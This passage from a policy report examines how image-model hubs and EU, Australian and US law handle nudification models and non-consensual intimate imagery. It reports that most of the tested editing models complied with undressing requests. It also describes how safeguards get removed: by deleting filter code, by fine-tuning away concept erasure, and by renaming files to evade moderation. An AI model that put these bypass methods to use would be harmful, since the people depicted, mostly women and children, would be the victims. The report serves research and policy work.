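Civitai banned requests for content depicting real people in August 2024. Ghosh and colleagues report that such requests continued and that some were still on the site when they wrote their paper, though a few of these may have been old, undeleted pages. The most active fifth of buyers had posted about 56% of these requests, so moderators could have caught many of them by watching a fairly small number of accounts.

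### The ban on real people

In April 2025, Civitai banned several kinds of fetish content under pressure from payment processors, the companies that handle card payments for websites. According to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*, Civitai also made content depicting real people harder to find and stopped users from earning money from it.

A month later, in *Policy Update* (2025), dated 22 May, Civitai announced a complete ban on models and images of real people, famous or private, even if the content was innocent. Civitai said it had to remove this content within the week to continue talks with specialist payment companies. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* adds that Civitai attributed the change partly to new regulations in the United States and Europe.

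Hawkins and colleagues counted almost 35,000 celebrity variants on the site at the end of 2024. Wagner and Cetinic later found that the site had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people after the ban. Uploads averaged almost 2,400 a month in December 2024, so five more months at that rate would explain most of the difference.

Payment companies therefore achieved in a few weeks what years of press reports had not. They had this power because Civitai sells a virtual currency and needs someone to process the payments. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that Tensor.Art, a similar site, also gave way and "temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity models. But payment companies have no particular duty to the people in the pictures. Their campaign also covered legal fetish content involving fictional adults, and the resulting ban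 covers a harmless portrait of a politician as well as a model variant made for non-consensual intimate imagery.

Stability AI also changed Civitai's behaviour when it revised its acceptable use policy to prohibit sexually explicit content from 31 July 2025, almost three years after it released the first Stable Diffusion. Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) announced that the site would withdraw Stability AI's core models from its own image generator on 30 July to comply. Such terms have little effect on people who run the model at home, but they can give the original releaser some continuing influence, mainly over large hosts that have a business to protect and want to stay within the terms.

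In early 2026, Civitai's safety rules still banned depictions of real people, along with depictions of minors and illegal explicit content. Civitai also advised creators to leave out pictures of minors when training a model that can produce sexual content, which implies that it still accepts sexual-content variants if they depict no real person. The ban therefore mainly covers variants that reproduce a particular person's likeness, and leaves open the possibility of using a sexual-content variant on a victim's photograph.

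### The files that moved to Hugging Face

Civitai gave uploaders a short period before it deleted their files, and volunteers used the time to copy them. They organised on the chat service Discord, and some shared software for moving files to Hugging Face in batches. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how a reporter found the copies. Wagner and Cetinic supplied a list of the deleted models with each file's hash, and the reporter looked up the hashes on an index site the volunteers had built. The index led the reporter to more than 5,000 of the models on Hugging Face.

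On Hugging Face, the files had names such as "LORA" or "Test model", so a search for an actress would find nothing, and a moderator who read the page wouldn't learn whom the model depicted. The volunteers kept that information on the separate website.

These 5,000 files are about a tenth of the 50,000 that Civitai deleted. The share that survived is probably higher, because the reporter could find only what the volunteers had indexed, and other copies may be on other sites or private computers. Cui and colleagues found that users of the 4chan board were still sharing thousands of working variants in early 2026. The ban made likeness variants harder for casual visitors to find, but people who were willing to look could still get them. It also ended Civitai's own part in advertising and ranking the variants and rewarding their makers.

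Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions. Its content policy prohibited sexual content "created without explicit consent" but did not explicitly ban models that depict real people. 404 Media notes that such models don't have to produce sexual content. Two of the copied files depicted Vladimir Putin, whom it says people might want to mock, but most depicted female celebrities.

In July 2025, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* examined some of the accounts that had uploaded the files. One prolific uploader mentioned the archive project in their profile. Hugging Face's head of communications replied that its team was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines, and encouraged people to report it. The company then removed some of the models.

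A year later, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found many others still there. Most of the uploaders from the earlier investigation also seemed to have kept their accounts. Hugging Face can reasonably say it didn't know what a file called "Test model" was for, but that excuse is much weaker for accounts that reporters had already named to the company.

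### The editing demonstrations

Hugging Face also hosts about 1.5 million Spaces, small applications that let visitors try a model in a web browser. Bouchaud and Semenzin investigated them for AI Forensics in the summer of 2026. They looked separately at the safeguards, the models and what visitors asked for.

To study the safeguards, researchers collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of generative task on 25 June, up to 100 for each. They then used a language model to search the source code of the nearly 500 Spaces that produce images or video for any checks the author had added. Only 3%, or about 15 Spaces, checked the finished picture, and none checked the written request or the uploaded photograph. Most of the Spaces with a check relied on the removable filter that came with Stable Diffusion.

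This method finds only the checks that a Space's author wrote into the code. If a Space sends its requests to another company's service, that company may filter them, so the protected share could be somewhat higher than 3%. The language model may also have misread some of the code.

Seven of the nine models behind the top-ranked editing Spaces complied when researchers plainly asked them to undress a woman. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, contrasts this with closed services such as ChatGPT and Gemini, which refuse such requests. The researchers made only one request per model, so the results can't show how often each model complies.

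To find out what visitors want, Bouchaud and Semenzin published their own image-editing Spaces for a week. They presented the Spaces as ordinary editing tools and asked people not to upload personal information or pictures they had no right to use. The Spaces recorded each request, generated nothing and showed every visitor an error message. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 1,081 submissions in 33 languages. They classified these with another AI model and checked a sample by hand.

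| Type of request | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 100% | 1,081 |
| Sexual | 73% of all requests | 789 |
| Undressing or sexualising the person in the picture | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| Targeting a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |
| Showing a recognisable public figure | 3.6% of all requests | 39 |

About 61% of everything these Spaces received was an attempt to sexualise someone, nearly always a woman, in an uploaded picture. Few of these people were public figures, which fits the evidence from 4chan that counts of celebrity variants miss most victims. But Bouchaud and Semenzin could not tell how many of the others were real, since visitors can also upload pictures of women who don't exist.

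The researchers describe the 73% as a lower bound because they did not advertise the Spaces as sexual, but this is doubtful because repeat requests may have inflated the figure. A visitor who wants to remove a background can go to many other tools after an error message, while one whom ChatGPT has already refused has fewer options and may try again with different wording, which would count as another submission. The researchers kept no account or device data, which protected the visitors but means they can't say how many people sent the 1,081 requests. The experiment is strong evidence that people try to use ordinary editing demonstrations to make NCII, but weaker evidence of how common this is among visitors.

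Some Hugging Face users had also published comparisons of undressing services. They scored each service on how well it preserved the person's face and often listed the cost. Hugging Face could delete such posts without having to solve any technical problem first.

### Hugging Face's reply

After the findings appeared on 28 July, Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers of editing tools had adopted, and said it was working on the problem. It also said filtering requests or scanning finished pictures across the whole platform was not technically possible. The magazine WIRED reported both statements, and Senator Margaret Wood Hassan repeated them in a letter to the company, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the United States Congress.

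Hassan asked whether Hugging Face had ever tried either measure and what had prevented it. She also asked how many tools the company had found that could make NCII, how many it had removed, and how it divided responsibility among itself, the operator of a Space and the developer of the model. She requested answers by 20 August. Loupia (2026) reports in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that France's High Commissioner for Children referred the findings to the European Commission, the police service Pharos and the media regulator Arcom.

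The company's technical objection is partly plausible. Each Space runs its author's own code, so Hugging Face may have no single place to add a filter that covers them all. But a hub can find dangerous Spaces by testing them, without watching every request. On 5 August, Bouchaud and Semenzin announced that they had built a prototype that does this automatically, and that it had found Spaces on Hugging Face able to produce NCII. Hugging Face can run this kind of search itself if an outside organisation can.

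Hugging Face's description of the gap also attributes the problem mainly to the tools' developers, who did leave out the filters. But Hugging Face runs many of the tools on its own computers and ranks them for visitors, and a simple search on the site for Spaces tagged as not safe for work returned undressing tools. Bouchaud and Semenzin criticize Hugging Face for moderating the tools so little, but stress that they don't accuse it of being the source of them.

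### Australia's duties for model hubs

Hubs have some duties under European Union law, but Australia has rules written specifically for them. Since 22 December 2024, an industry standard has applied to "model distribution platforms", which are services that let users upload models and whose purposes include making models available. A hub's terms must require each uploader to take appropriate steps to minimise the risk that a model will generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. The hub must also investigate reports and act when it learns that someone has used a model to generate such material.

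The regulator is the eSafety Commissioner. eSafety's *Log 200 Document Set* (2026), a release of emails from 2025, records a long disagreement with GitHub, Microsoft's site for sharing program code. eSafety considered GitHub a model distribution platform and doubted that it was complying. Its example was Stable Diffusion 1.5, which research had linked to CSAM in its training data and its use. eSafety wrote that GitHub might have removed the original, but that the same model or a very similar one seemed to be available there.

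GitHub replied that it was not designed to distribute models. It blocks ordinary files larger than about 105 megabytes, while a full model usually takes up several gigabytes. Its separate system for large files also has limits. GitHub also argued that it couldn't detect misuse because it doesn't run the models people upload.

eSafety answered that distributing models has to be only one purpose of a site, not its main one. It also pointed out that users can split a model into several files, so it doesn't matter if GitHub is poorly suited to the job. It added that the rules cover code and instructions for models hosted elsewhere. GitHub's next reply still disputed this reading.

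eSafety has the better argument about size, since a LoRA file can be small enough to fit under GitHub's ordinary limit. GitHub is right that it can't see what people generate at home, but the duties in eSafety's emails don't require that. A site can write suitable terms, investigate a complaint and delete a file that someone has identified without running any model.

In November 2025, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, announced that Hugging Face had changed its terms after warnings that Australians were using models from the site to depict real children, including survivors of sexual abuse. All account holders must now take steps to prevent such misuse of the models they upload. If Hugging Face learns of a breach and fails to act, eSafety can seek penalties of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars.

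The new terms cover only child sexual exploitation and pro-terror material, so they do nothing directly for adult women, who are most of the known victims of non-consensual intimate imagery. They also rely on uploaders to follow them. About seven months later, the AI Forensics audit found almost no checks in popular Spaces, even though some visitors were trying to undress children. The terms may have had more effect on downloadable models, which the audit did not cover, but there is little sign that they changed how people build Spaces.

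### What modifiers make of the rules

Rules for uploaders work only if uploaders can and will follow them. For *Policy or Community?* (2026), Kang, Lin and Hwang interviewed 19 people in the United States who fine-tune image models, mostly as a hobby, and showed them a guideline based on Civitai's safety rules. Twelve agreed that hosting sites should act firmly against models that can cause serious harm. Some thought strict rules would attract more users.

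The other seven were less willing to accept strict rules, mainly because they weren't sure they could comply. A modifier may combine several models and know little about how other people trained them. One participant had found harmful models while doing this and now tested other people's work before using it. Another had learned that people were using his model to make pornographic pictures, which he had never wanted. Their doubts about complying are reasonable, given the evidence that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a safeguard. The participants found the existing guidance too vague and wanted hubs to explain which training pictures were acceptable and how to check a finished model.

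A man who made models for football memes objected to the ban on depicting real people, since he couldn't joke about players without showing them. Another participant blamed audiences for the supply of offensive models. He said that because "ethics are boring", creators make such models to get attention.

Many participants paid more attention to their own communities, often private groups on Discord, than to a hub's rules. These groups might expel someone for copying another member's model without credit. But one participant reported that his community did not strictly enforce rules against models capable of explicit harm unless the harm affected its members. The victims of NCII are almost always outsiders, so they can't count on these communities to protect them.

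Nineteen volunteers can't represent everyone who modifies models, and people who make NCII variants are unlikely to sign up for a university interview. Kang and colleagues also noticed in pilot interviews that people tended to give respectable answers about responsibility. So real support for firm rules is probably lower than twelve in nineteen. The importance of communities is easier to believe, because the people who copied Civitai's banned models to Hugging Face organised on Discord.

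### How well each method works

**File matching** compares the hash of an uploaded file with a list of hashes of banned files. It identifies an exact copy even if the file has been renamed, so it would suit the 5,000 files on Hugging Face, whose hashes Civitai had already published. It misses new variants and old ones that someone has trained further or merged with another model, because any change to a file gives it a different hash. It almost never mistakes one file for another, but it applies every decision made in compiling the list. If Hugging Face adopted Civitai's list of deleted models, it would also remove the two models of Putin.

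Searching names, tags and descriptions is easy and requires no list of files. It would find the undressing tools that their own authors had tagged as not safe for work. It fails when uploaders choose bland names, as the volunteers did on Hugging Face, and it misses models of private individuals whose names no moderator would recognise. It also produces false alarms, because a celebrity's name may belong to somebody else or appear in the description of a harmless model. A search is therefore a good way to choose files for human review, but it is too unreliable for deleting them automatically.

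A gated download requires people to log in and accept conditions, and sometimes to wait for the uploader's approval. This may discourage a curious teenager, and it gives the hub a record of who took the file. The gate doesn't help once an approved user passes on a copy, and an uploader who wants to spread an abusive variant has no reason to refuse anyone. Gates can also hide abuse from outsiders. AI Forensics left gated and private Spaces out of its audit, so it didn't learn what they contained. Honest users lose some privacy and convenience, and researchers may have to wait for access.

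Checks on hosted demonstrations are the most promising method, because the hub can observe what a tool does instead of relying on its name. A hub could give each editing Space a test picture of an invented adult, as AI Forensics did, and repeat the test whenever the author changes the code. The test would still miss a Space that passes but complies with a differently worded request, and it would have no effect on models that people download. The risk of blocking lawful use depends on how the hub responds to a failed test. Seven of the nine leading models would have failed, so removing every Space that fails would also remove tools that people use to repair old photographs. Requiring those Spaces to add a filter would affect ordinary users much less. The filter would block some consensual nudity and, like the one on Alibaba's own service, would miss some unsafe requests.

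Removing a base model has the widest reach, since a LoRA file is useless without the model it modifies. Removal makes most sense for a model like Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose training data contained CSAM, because there the objection is to the model itself. But it comes late as a way to prevent abuse, because many people already have copies and a nearly identical model can remain available after the original is gone, as eSafety's complaint to GitHub shows. It also harms lawful users more than other methods do, since counts by Kamachee and colleagues imply that most of Civitai's variants of the first Stable Diffusion generation had no not-safe-for-work tag. Civitai took a narrower step when it withdrew Stability AI's models from its own generator. Visitors who relied on the site to run those models lost access, but people with their own copies and a suitable computer could still use them.

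## What does European Union law require of the original releaser?

Since 2 December 2026, the European Union has banned AI systems that make NCII or CSAM. A company that runs its own image service in the EU clearly needs safeguards against both. The ban's requirements for a company that only publishes a model's weights are much less clear. The law can be read as exempting such a company or as holding it to nearly the same standard as a service operator, and no court has yet decided which reading is correct.

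### What the bans cover

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and its Article 5 lists forbidden practices. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* added two more. Point (ba) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic pictures, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person engaged in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. Point (bb) covers systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent. Alexandersson (2026) notes in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, a commentary on a Swedish digital-rights site, that the ban applies even if the child is fictional. The exceptions to point (bb) are narrow and include police work and safety testing.

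The ban on NCII doesn't cover all nudity. Recital 12 of the regulation excludes pictures of people who don't exist, cartoonish or physically impossible bodies, and pictures that leave the intimate parts covered. (Recitals are explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, which courts use to interpret the binding articles but not to override them.) Article 5(1b) also excludes edits to an existing intimate picture, such as brightening it, that neither make it more revealing nor change the sexual activity in it. Point (ba) therefore doesn't stop a company from releasing a model that can draw nude people who don't exist. The company's legal problem is that the model might also depict real people, either because it accepts photographs or because it learned famous faces in training.

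The bans apply to providers, who supply a system in the EU for the first time or put it into service, and to deployers, who use one. A deployer breaks the law only by using a system in order to make the forbidden material. A deployer who generates a nude by accident does not break it, and neither does one who uses a system for lawful purposes, even if its provider should have protected it better.

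Contrary to what Alexandersson writes, the ban probably does not bind private individuals, because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. Someone who digitally undresses a colleague in a photograph at home is more likely to face national criminal law, which the new regulation leaves in place. Lawmakers were mainly concerned with suppliers. Euronews (2026) quotes Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, as saying that they could not enforce human behaviour and so were "going against the technology itself".

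### The test for providers

A provider breaks the ban if making the forbidden material is the system's intended purpose. If it isn't, Article 5(1a) prohibits supplying the system only when all of these conditions hold:

- The system's design, training, capabilities or interface make such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome".
- Nobody needs to make a "significant technical modification" to get that outcome.
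- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards that reliably prevent the outcome and correct any misuse that comes to light.

Under the AI Act, a system's intended purpose is what the provider says it is for, including in its instructions and advertising. An app that promises to remove people's clothes therefore fails on its stated purpose alone, but for a general photo editor, a regulator would have to go through the longer list.

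Foreseeability is the easiest of those conditions to prove. Given Stable Diffusion's history, no developer of a realistic image or video model can plausibly claim it didn't expect people to try. The "reproducible" condition is stricter and probably requires more than one bad picture. AI Forensics made only one undressing request to each editing model it tested, so a regulator would need to repeat the test.

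The regulation doesn't define a "significant technical modification". Rewording a request obviously isn't one. Deleting the line of code that runs an external filter probably isn't either, since anyone who can follow a short guide can do it. This puts a releaser who relies only on such a filter in a weak position. Retraining a model for weeks is clearly significant. LoRA falls in between, because training a LoRA file takes some skill but using one that somebody else has made can take only a few clicks.

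A regulator could judge whether a modification is significant by the effort it takes the user or by what it adds to the model. The wording favours the second approach, because Article 5(1a) refers to what the system's own training and capabilities make foreseeable. On that view, deleting a filter is minor because it only exposes something the model could already do, while adding a LoRA file that enables the model to draw something new is significant, however easy the file is to install. This is an interpretation, and a regulator worried about teenagers with ready-made files could reasonably choose effort instead.

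Recital 12 gives examples of safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and finished pictures, and detecting abuse. Safeguards are adequate under the recital if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. That is looser than Article 5(1a), which requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" it. Gandikota and colleagues cut nudity by five-sixths with concept erasure. A company could call that a sufficient reduction, but it would struggle to call it reliable prevention.

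The recital also requires safeguards to account only for foreseeable ways around them that need no significant technical modification. If fine-tuning counts as a significant modification, the law doesn't require releasers to make their models resist it, which nobody yet knows how to do well. If it doesn't count, few open-weight image models could meet the standard, because modifiers can retrain nearly all of them.

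### Correcting misuse after release

A provider must also respond when it sees or hears about misuse. Under the European Union's recital 12, corrective measures must be reasonable for the particular system, "including its release and distribution strategy (such as open-source releases)". A company that runs a service can block an account or tighten a filter the same day, and the recital suggests ways for providers that keep this kind of control to track and report misuse.

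The recital doesn't list what an open releaser should do instead. The releaser could publish a safer version, warn the people who build apps on the old one, or ask hubs to remove abusive variants.

This allowance covers only corrective measures. The recital separately says that preventive measures should be reasonable for the specific system, and it doesn't relax that standard for open releases. A company therefore can't argue that it needed no safeguards because it was going to publish the weights. Arguably, it should do more before release because it can do so little afterwards, though the regulation doesn't state this.

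Another problem is that the recitals on the bans don't explain how to treat older models that people have already downloaded. Koever (2026) writes in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, an explainer by the German news site netzpolitik.org, that companies had until 2 December to adapt their systems. A website operator can do this, but Stability AI published its first models in 2022 and can't adapt the downloaded copies. "Placing on the market" refers to the first time somebody supplies a product in the EU, which for those models was long ago.

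### Weights and the word "system"

Both bans apply to an "AI system", and neither mentions a model. The AI Act distinguishes between the two. The guide *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* cites recital 97 of the Act, under which a model becomes a system only when somebody adds other components, such as a user interface.

A company that publishes only weights can therefore argue that Article 5 doesn't apply to it and that the provider is whoever turns the weights into a working tool. Alexandersson also considers it far from obvious that the ban covers distributing weights in the same way as it covers supplying a finished system.

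Two passages in the law weigh against this argument. Article 5(1a) refers to a system's training and architecture, which the model's developer decides and an app operator often can't change. Recital 12 mentions open-source releases and lists data cleaning among the safeguards. They suggest that lawmakers were thinking about model developers, but they don't prove it, because a company can also release a complete app as open source.

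Companies often publish more than weights. If they add code that runs the model, a simple interface and an online demonstration, the demonstration is a system, and the downloadable package may be one too. A strict distinction between models and systems would then encourage companies to publish only the weights, because they would risk a fine for publishing an interface with a weak filter but not for leaving the interface to volunteers.

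The European Commission's press release of 2 December, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, announces draft guidelines on how the bans work. Anyone can comment on the draft until 8 January 2027. The final version may influence how authorities treat open weights, but it can't settle the matter. The Commission described its earlier guidelines on Article 5 as non-binding and left authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

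### What the open-source exemption leaves out

The AI Act exempts many systems released under free and open-source licences from its rules. As Alexandersson points out, this exemption doesn't cover practices that Article 5 prohibits, so a nudification tool is still illegal if its developer releases the code openly.

A different exemption applies to open-source developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. Providers of these models have duties under the Act even if they never build a system. According to the European Commission's summary of its guidelines, a model that turns text into pictures or video counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. Providers that use a free and open-source licence and meet certain transparency conditions are exempt from some of the duties, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish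 a summary of the training data.

These duties do little to prevent fake nudes because they mostly cover documentation, copyright and transparency. None of the basic duties requires a developer to remove pornography from its training data. Only developers of models with "systemic risk" must assess and reduce serious risks, and the Act presumes such risk only when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the general threshold.

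Some older image models may not even reach the general threshold. Gandikota and colleagues put the training of Stable Diffusion 2.0 at 150,000 processor hours. Suppose that each processor averaged 10¹⁴ operations a second, which is a rough assumption. The total would be

150,000 × 3,600 × 10¹⁴ = 5.4 × 10²²

or about half the threshold. At twice that speed, the model would just exceed it. The threshold is only an indication, but this uncertainty affects a family of models that people have misused on a large scale.

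### When a modifier becomes a model provider

Under the same guidelines, a person who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than one third of the computing used to train the original. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, calls this an "indicative criterion" and adds that the modifier's duties cover only the modification. Another law firm, Freshfields, notes that these guidelines aren't binding either, but that the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

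Hardly any LoRA could reach that level. For a base model that took exactly 10²³ operations to train, the one-third threshold is about 3.3 × 10²². A home computer running at 10¹⁴ operations a second would perform 9 × 10¹⁶ in the 15 minutes that some guides give for training a LoRA. The threshold is about 370,000 times higher, and the computer would have to run for more than ten years to reach it.

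The AI Act can apply to people who make LoRA files, because the one-third rule determines only who has the documentation duties of a model provider. A person who uses very little computing power to build a prohibited system can still be the provider of that system under Article 5. The rule also does not transfer the original releaser's own duties to the modifier.

### Five cases

| Case | Does the Article 5 ban apply? | How certain is this? |
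|---|---|---|
| Nudification app | Yes, to the operator | The text settles it |
| Unmodified editor that undresses people on request | Yes, to whoever supplies it as a working tool without adequate safeguards | Clear for the tool, disputed for the weights alone |
| Filtered base model that needs a LoRA to make NCII | Probably not to the original releaser | Depends on what counts as a significant modification |
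| Maker of a LoRA for undressing people | Yes, if they supply a complete system commercially | Disputed for a LoRA file alone, and doubtful for a hobbyist |
| Model hub | Probably not, if it only hosts other people's files | Interpretation |

Under Recital 12, the provider of a system whose purpose is to make intimate pictures of real people must distribute it in a way that makes it possible to collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent reliably. The operator of a nudification app therefore can't rely on customers ticking a box to promise they have consent, because the box records only what the customer claims. A freely downloadable model built for this purpose probably couldn't meet the requirement, because nobody checks for consent once the user has the file.

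When an image editor is used unmodified, the law may not cover the company that did most to create the problem. Suppose a developer trains a model that undresses people on request and publishes the weights, and a small business builds a website on it. The business is the provider of a system and needs safeguards. If weights alone aren't a system, the developer has no duty under Article 5, even though nobody modified its model. If the developer also offers an online demonstration, it is the provider of that demonstration and must add safeguards to it.

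The releaser of a filtered base model is in a stronger position, because recital 12 names cleaning the training data as a safeguard and the abusive ability comes from somebody else's training. But if the base model can still redraw a photographed woman as a convincing nude without any LoRA, the filter is not an adequate safeguard, and the releaser is in the same position as the releaser of the unmodified editor. A company would need test results to show that its model can't do this, and most releasers of video models have published none.

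Alexandersson treats a developer who makes a LoRA for undressing people as a provider. The developer's purpose is clear enough, but a LoRA file is even further from a complete system than the base model, since it can't make a picture by itself. Alexandersson's argument is stronger if the developer merges the file into a full model and packages it with an interface. Makers of likeness variants or general sexual-content variants can more easily deny that NCII is the intended purpose.

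Hobbyists may also escape the Act's obligations because their releases may not count as commercial. *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, a guide by the law firm Bird & Bird, explains that placing a model or system on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time, wherever the provider is based. The Act's definition of making something available also requires a commercial activity, though the product itself can be free. A company that gives away weights to attract customers probably meets this condition, but someone who uploads a LoRA file under a pseudonym and earns nothing from it may not. Much of the material on model hubs comes from such people.

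### What model hubs owe under the Digital Services Act

A hub that stores someone else's file didn't develop it and usually isn't the first to supply it, so the hub fits poorly into Article 5. It would be a provider of any image generator it built and offered under its own name. Hugging Face's Spaces are harder to classify, because a user writes the application but the company's computers run it.

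The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries, applies to model hubs. A hub isn't liable for illegal material it doesn't know about, but it can lose this protection if it learns of the material and fails to act quickly. It must give people a way to report illegal content. Unless it is a small business, a hub that makes files public must also suspend users who frequently upload manifestly illegal content. Hubs have no general duty to search everything they store.

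The uncertainty about weights also affects these duties. A hub must act on illegal content, such as a photograph of abuse. A LoRA file called "Test model" might also be illegal content, but only if the AI Act's ban covers supplying such files. A hub that wanted to wait could tell a victim that this was an open legal question. It would have less of an excuse to wait if visitors could run an undressing tool on its site.

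The law's strongest duties don't apply to most hosts. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Targeted and Ignored*, a policy brief for the German think tank Agora Digital, that only very large platforms and search engines have to assess and reduce risks such as gender-based violence. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and Civitai had only about 12 million monthly visitors worldwide in late 2024. Smaller sites have to respond to reports, so a victim must first find the material.

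In late September 2026, Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 46 women and four men to sexual deepfakes. Only eight of these members, all women, appeared in manipulated pictures that were still online. Another 22 appeared on pages that put a link to a nudification tool next to their biography or portrait. In such cases there may be no fake picture to report, even though visitors can follow the link to make one.

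### Who should answer when somebody removes a safeguard?

While lawmakers were still negotiating the bans, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch warned them not to make open-source developers liable for everything that others do with their models. Its April policy brief, *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026), proposes that anyone who builds on a model and removes its protection should be liable instead of the developer, and that Article 5 should then apply to the new system. The brief argues that no developer can guarantee that nobody will get around a safeguard.

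Koever writes that under the final rules, a deliberately modified open model counts as a new system for which the modifier is liable. That is a sensible reading, but it isn't in the text of Article 5 or recital 12. The AI Act does contain an explicit rule of this kind for high-risk systems, such as some used in medicine or hiring. Under Article 25, when someone else becomes the provider of a high-risk system, the initial provider stops being the provider of that specific system. Lawmakers amended Article 25 in the same regulation that introduced the new bans, but didn't write an equivalent rule for the bans. A modifier can become a provider under the general definition, but that doesn't necessarily free the original releaser from liability.

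In a brief published in October, after the regulation had passed, Shultz and colleagues call for extending the ban to "the misuse of open-weight models" and to pages that direct visitors to nudification tools. They also recommend making businesses in the supply chain liable if they fail to prevent abuse.

The two proposals conflict less than they seem to. Shultz and colleagues' list of businesses covers app stores, payment providers, hosts and domain registrars, but not model developers. A rule against misusing open weights could apply to modifiers and app operators, whom AlgorithmWatch also wants to hold liable. AlgorithmWatch doesn't ask for immunity for developers. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann would protect only those who take reasonable precautions, and they want safeguards in the underlying model as well as in the way it handles requests.

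The harder disagreement is about safeguards that work but are easily removed. Concept erasure is an example, because even harmless fine-tuning can undo much of it. AlgorithmWatch would spare a system that people can bypass only with "considerable effort". Under that standard, a developer who knows how easily concept erasure can be undone and releases the model anyway would arguably be liable, despite having taken a precaution.

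### Fines and enforcers

A company that breaks the bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover. For most companies, the limit is the higher of the two. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, explains that for small and medium-sized companies it is the lower. A large company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €140 million, and a small one with a turnover of €2 million up to €140,000. The lower limit protects start-ups that publish models, but also small businesses that sell fake nudes, for which an order to withdraw the product may matter more than the fine.

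National authorities and the Commission's AI Office share enforcement. The AI Office is generally responsible when one company or corporate group develops both a general-purpose model and the system built on it. It also supervises AI systems that are part of very large platforms. National authorities handle most of the rest, including independent apps built on someone else's open model. The AI Office would therefore usually oversee an original releaser's own image service, while a national regulator would oversee a nudification site using the same weights. In Germany, that regulator is the Bundesnetzagentur, which according to Koever has received more than 40 new staff positions for its work under the AI Act.

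Victims and organisations can complain to these authorities or go to court themselves. On the day the bans began to apply, the European Commission also used the Digital Services Act to request information from Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about the spread of nudification apps. All four help people find or download such apps. The Commission's announcement mentions no request to a model hub or an original releaser.

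That same morning, Mantzarlis, working with Shultz for the publication Indicator, found that nine of the ten most visited nudification sites were still reachable in Germany and Italy (*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, 2026). The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, about a sixth of their worldwide total. Most of the largest sites therefore hadn't withdrawn from these countries in advance, though a check on the first day can't show whether the ban will work.

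The investigators also tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture, to avoid using a real person's photograph. None rejected it because of its content, eight began to undress it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. These results don't prove a violation, because the ban on NCII protects only identifiable people, and a site could in theory detect that the picture was artificial. Mantzarlis therefore suggests giving regulators full access to the sites' image processing, or a legal way to test the sites with photographs that real people have donated for the purpose.

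At least two of the sites sent pictures to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Evidence of which model a nudification site runs is rare, and in this case it depends on the sites' own labels. The sites' operators are the obvious targets under Article 5. To act against Alibaba over the published weights, a regulator would have to show that the weights count as a system, that the model could undress people without significant modification, and that its safeguards were inadequate. Alibaba would have a much better defence if the operators had fine-tuned the model first.

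## How far do United States and United Kingdom laws reach the original releaser?

Most of the relevant American and British laws apply to people who make or share abusive pictures, or to businesses that offer nudification. Minnesota's House File 1606 goes further by covering downloadable software, and its text doesn't require the supplier to know about the abuse. Publishing the weights of a capable image-editing model might therefore break it. But a federal appeals court put the law on hold in October 2026, in a case about Grok, a closed service.

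| Law | Whom it mainly binds | Knowledge or intent required | Could publishing base weights break it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota House File 1606 | Whoever owns or controls a service or piece of software | None stated | Possibly, if the model undresses people without much skill from the user |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, criminal offence | Whoever publishes the picture | Knowing publication | Very unlikely |
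| TAKE IT DOWN Act, removal duty | Sites for user-posted material | A valid request to the site | No |
| California's deepfake pornography law | Makers and sharers of pictures, nudification services and their suppliers | Knowledge or recklessness, sometimes presumed after notice | Unlikely for a general release |
| Offence of creating an intimate image, England and Wales | The user | Intent, and no reasonable belief in consent | Not by itself |
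| UK offence on CSAM generators, as first proposed | Makers, modifiers, suppliers and possessors | The tool must be made or adapted for CSAM | Not for a general-purpose model |

### What Minnesota's law prohibits

The Minnesota Legislature's *CHAPTER 72--H.F.No. 1606* prohibits anyone who "owns or controls a website, application, software, program, or other service" from allowing a user to access, download or use it to "nudify" a picture, and from nudifying one on a user's behalf. It also prohibits anyone from advertising a service that does either.

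Under this law, nudifying a picture means altering or generating it so that it shows an intimate part not shown in an original picture of an identifiable person. The result must be so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the body part belongs to that person. The definition excludes invented people and obvious cartoons.

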